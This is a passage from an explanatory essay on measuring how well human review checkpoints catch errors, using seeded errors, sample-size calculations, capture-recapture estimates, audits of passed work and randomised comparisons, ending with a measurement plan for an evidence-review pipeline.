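Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, tested a more realistic setting by slipping faulty radiation treatment plans into the weekly meetings where physicians review one another's cases. The physicians caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. According to *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, the time spent on a plan and its place in the meeting may have affected detection. Talcott and colleagues suggest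 shorter meetings and routinely including faulty plans as a test.

A third experiment shows why false alarms matter. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five physicists reviewed 20 treatment plans made by automated software. Four plans had the wrong safety margin around the area to be treated. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but also objected to 37%, 69% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. Judged by catch rate alone, these three would look perfect, even though one objected to almost every plan. The same five physicists caught 80% of wrong prescriptions with no false alarms, so the difficulty was in judging margins by eye.

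### How many seeds are enough?

If the seeds are a fair sample and the reviewers judge them independently, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of seeds)

| Seeds | Margin at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

This formula fails when reviewers catch every seeded error, because it gives a margin of zero. Reviewers who miss 10% of errors would still catch all of 30 seeded errors about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so a perfect result is compatible with a true miss rate near 10%. When reviewers miss none, dividing 3 by the number of seeded errors gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the miss rate.

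Comparing two designs takes more seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in catch rate from 60% to 80%, a team needs about 80 seeds for each design. For an improvement from 60% to 70%, it needs about 360 for each.

Ranking individual reviewers is even harder. In psychology, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average score was below 90%. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took 214 events on average. Most pipeline teams will never have that many seeded errors per reviewer, so they shouldn't rank reviewers, though they can still measure the checkpoint as a whole.

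Planting errors at a higher rate gives a quicker but less accurate estimate of the catch rate, because it makes errors more common than usual. If 1% of items contain a real error and the team plants errors in another 4%, reviewers see five times as many errors as usual. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of planted cancers during normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. When six of them later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. That session was also obviously an experiment, so the higher share of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

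A team that seeds one error per 100 items needs 10,000 items to place 100 seeds. If it can't wait that long, it could seed more heavily and treat the measured catch rate as an upper estimate. It could also keep seeding permanently, as airports do partly to keep screeners alert. The higher catch rate might then apply to real errors too, but only while the seeding continues and reviewers can't recognise the seeds.

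### Testing staff without warning

Reviewers can know about the seeding programme as long as they don't know which items are seeds. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study had given written consent, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so openness probably raises the measured catch rate somewhat. That seems acceptable, since it avoids deceiving colleagues about whether anyone is testing them.

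How managers use the results matters more. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. A reviewer who has seen ten seeds could easily miss four by bad luck. Penalties based on so few seeds would be unfair and would give reviewers a reason to warn one another about seeds. Reporting results for the whole team avoids both problems.

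### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain without planting test errors. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some fish, release them and count how many of the marked fish appear in the next catch. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits the mathematician George Pólya with applying it to proofreading in 1975.

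Suppose reviewer A finds 24 errors in a document, reviewer B separately finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. B found half of A's errors, so B presumably found about half of all the errors. If 20 is half, the total is 40:

total = 24 × 20 ÷ 12 = 40

Together they found 32 different errors (24 + 20 − 12), so about 8 remain. The overlap also gives each reviewer's catch rate, which is 60% for A (12 of B's 20) and 50% for B (12 of A's 24).

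This estimate is imprecise when the counts are small. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives a formula that allows for the chance that the true total is much larger. For this example, it gives about 10 remaining errors, with a standard deviation of about 6. The paper also applies the formula to a literature review in which two authors found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. The formula gives an estimate of only about four relevant papers that neither had found.

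The method assumes that B is as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. If the errors A missed are harder to find, B might find only a quarter of them. B's 8 extra errors would then mean that A missed 32, so the total would be 24 + 32 = 56, and 24 errors would remain undetected instead of 8.

The estimate can be far too low or too high. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard errors, each reviewer finds 60 and they share about 48. The formula gives a total of 75, which implies that 3 remain, when 28 do. If the reviewers instead use methods with opposite strengths, they share only about 24 and the formula gives a total of about 152, although fewer than 4 of the 100 errors remain. The estimate of remaining errors is therefore lowest when reviewers tend to miss the same ones. False alarms also distort the estimate, so someone has to confirm each finding before counting it.

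Capture-recapture estimates are more accurate with more reviewers. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) tested several versions of the method and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and they substantially underestimated the remaining defects. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same bias in counts of infections and recommends at least three sources. With only two reviewers of the same kind, a team should treat the result as a minimum. Webster and Kemp reasonably argue that even a minimum is better than no estimate.

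### Auditing work that passed

An audit looks for real errors instead of planted ones. An expert takes a random sample of the work that the reviewer approved and re-examines it using the original sources.

In the opening example, the reviewer passed 848 of 1,000 runs and correctly stopped 111. If an expert audits 100 of the passed runs and finds errors in nine, that suggests about 76 errors among all 848, and a catch rate of 111 ÷ (111 + 76), or 59%. With only nine errors in the sample, the true rate could plausibly lie between 45% and 73%. The expert will also miss some errors, which makes the checkpoint look better than it is. Adding a few seeds to the audit sample would show how large this effect is.

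The expert shouldn't know which items someone already suspects. Breast-screening programmes often re-examine the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. In *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (1989), Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues did this for 158 cancers and judged that screening had missed 26% of them. Most of the others had left no suspicious sign on the earlier images. Evans and colleagues report that such estimates range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the expert knows about the later cancer. Mixing suspect items with ordinary ones keeps the expert from judging with hindsight.

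An audit can also measure how often a reviewer and a model make the same mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes recording a clinician's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then scoring both against an agreed standard. In its example, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. A much higher rate would mean the clinician is a weaker check on the model than the two accuracy scores suggest.

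### Comparing runs with and without the checkpoint

A catch rate leaves out some of a checkpoint's effects. People doing the earlier work may take less care because someone will check it, and reviewers may introduce errors or delay a result that was already correct. To measure these effects too, a team can randomly assign runs to go through the checkpoint or skip it.

Auditors then count the errors in the finished outputs and rate the harm each error could do, without knowing which runs had a check. The team also compares the time to release, the hours of review and the cost of reruns. Nobody should act on the unchecked outputs until the audit is over, and high-stakes actions should be run in a test environment.

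Comparing runs that happened to receive different amounts of review is easier but much less reliable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking the share of AI-written work with defects at each level of human oversight. This would help spot changes over time, but if people review the riskiest work most closely, that work could have more defects even when the reviews are effective.

A randomised comparison needs many runs when errors are rare. In the opening example, the checkpoint reduces the share of wrong outputs from 18.5% to 7.4%, and about 140 runs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. If the pipeline improves until the rates are 1% and 0.4%, the team needs about 3,000 runs in each group. Seeded errors are then the more practical measure, and the team can reserve randomised comparisons for deciding whether to keep an expensive checkpoint.

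### A measurement plan for the evidence review

The comparison of final, midpoint and stage-by-stage review described earlier assumed that reviewers catch every error they could reasonably identify. A team running the five-step evidence review could replace that assumption with measured rates, using a plan like this:

| Step | Example of a seeded error | Seeds | Where to plant them |
|---|---|---|---|
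| Frame the question | The criteria exclude an eligible group of patients | 30 | Mock protocols, since each real review has only one |
| Find the studies | An eligible trial appears on the excluded list | 100 | Live lists |
| Extract the numbers | The two groups' counts are swapped | 100, in four types | Live tables |
| Analyse | The pooled estimate predates a correction | 50 | Copies of finished analyses |
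| Write up | The text claims a benefit that the numbers don't support | 50 | Draft manuscripts |

The extraction seeds could also include inverted odds ratios, numbers from the wrong time point and missing outcomes, with 25 of each type. A review of 20 trials with 18 critical entries each has 360 entries, so at one seed per 100 entries, the team would need about 28 reviews to plant all 100 seeds. A team that does fewer reviews could use mock reviews, but the catch rate would probably be higher than in real ones.

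For every item, the software should log:

- the step, the type of error, and whether it was seeded or real
- which sources the reviewer opened
- the decision, the reason for it and the time it took
- how long the reviewer had been working and how many items they had already seen
- whether the final report contained the correction

These records show where planted errors get through. If reviewers never opened the trial report, the team could put it beside the table. If they saw the problem and approved the table anyway, they may need more time or authority. If they corrected the table but the manuscript still has the old odds ratio, the rerun didn't carry the correction forward.

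The team should report catches and false alarms for each type of error, with the number of seeds and the interval. It should also report results by time on shift. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes airport data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The team should keep the breakdowns by type and time separate, because 100 seeds divided among four error types and three time bands would leave about eight in each group.

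The team should decide what the results will mean before it plants any errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends this for its audits, and says that a site whose interval includes the threshold must examine more cases or restrict how it uses the model. Suppose the team wants to catch at least 80% of swapped groups and plants 25. By the method Gopan and colleagues used for their intervals, 24 or 25 catches would put the whole interval above 80%, and the team could keep the checkpoint. With 16 or fewer, the whole interval would be below 80%, and the team should redesign the checkpoint. With 17 to 23, the team should plant more swaps and have a second person extract the critical numbers in the meantime.

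Whether to remove a checkpoint depends on how many hours it takes as well as its catch rate. Suppose the extraction checkpoint takes four hours per review, 4% of reviews reach it with a serious error, and it catches 60% of those errors. In 100 reviews, the team spends 400 hours to catch 2.4 errors, or about 167 hours per error. That may be worthwhile for a national treatment guideline. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.4%, each catch takes nearly 1,700 hours, and the team should see whether a shorter check of the few numbers the conclusion depends on would catch most of the same errors. If not, it could drop the checkpoint for a random half of its reviews and audit the results before release. It could then remove the checkpoint altogether if even the largest plausible benefit wouldn't justify the hours.
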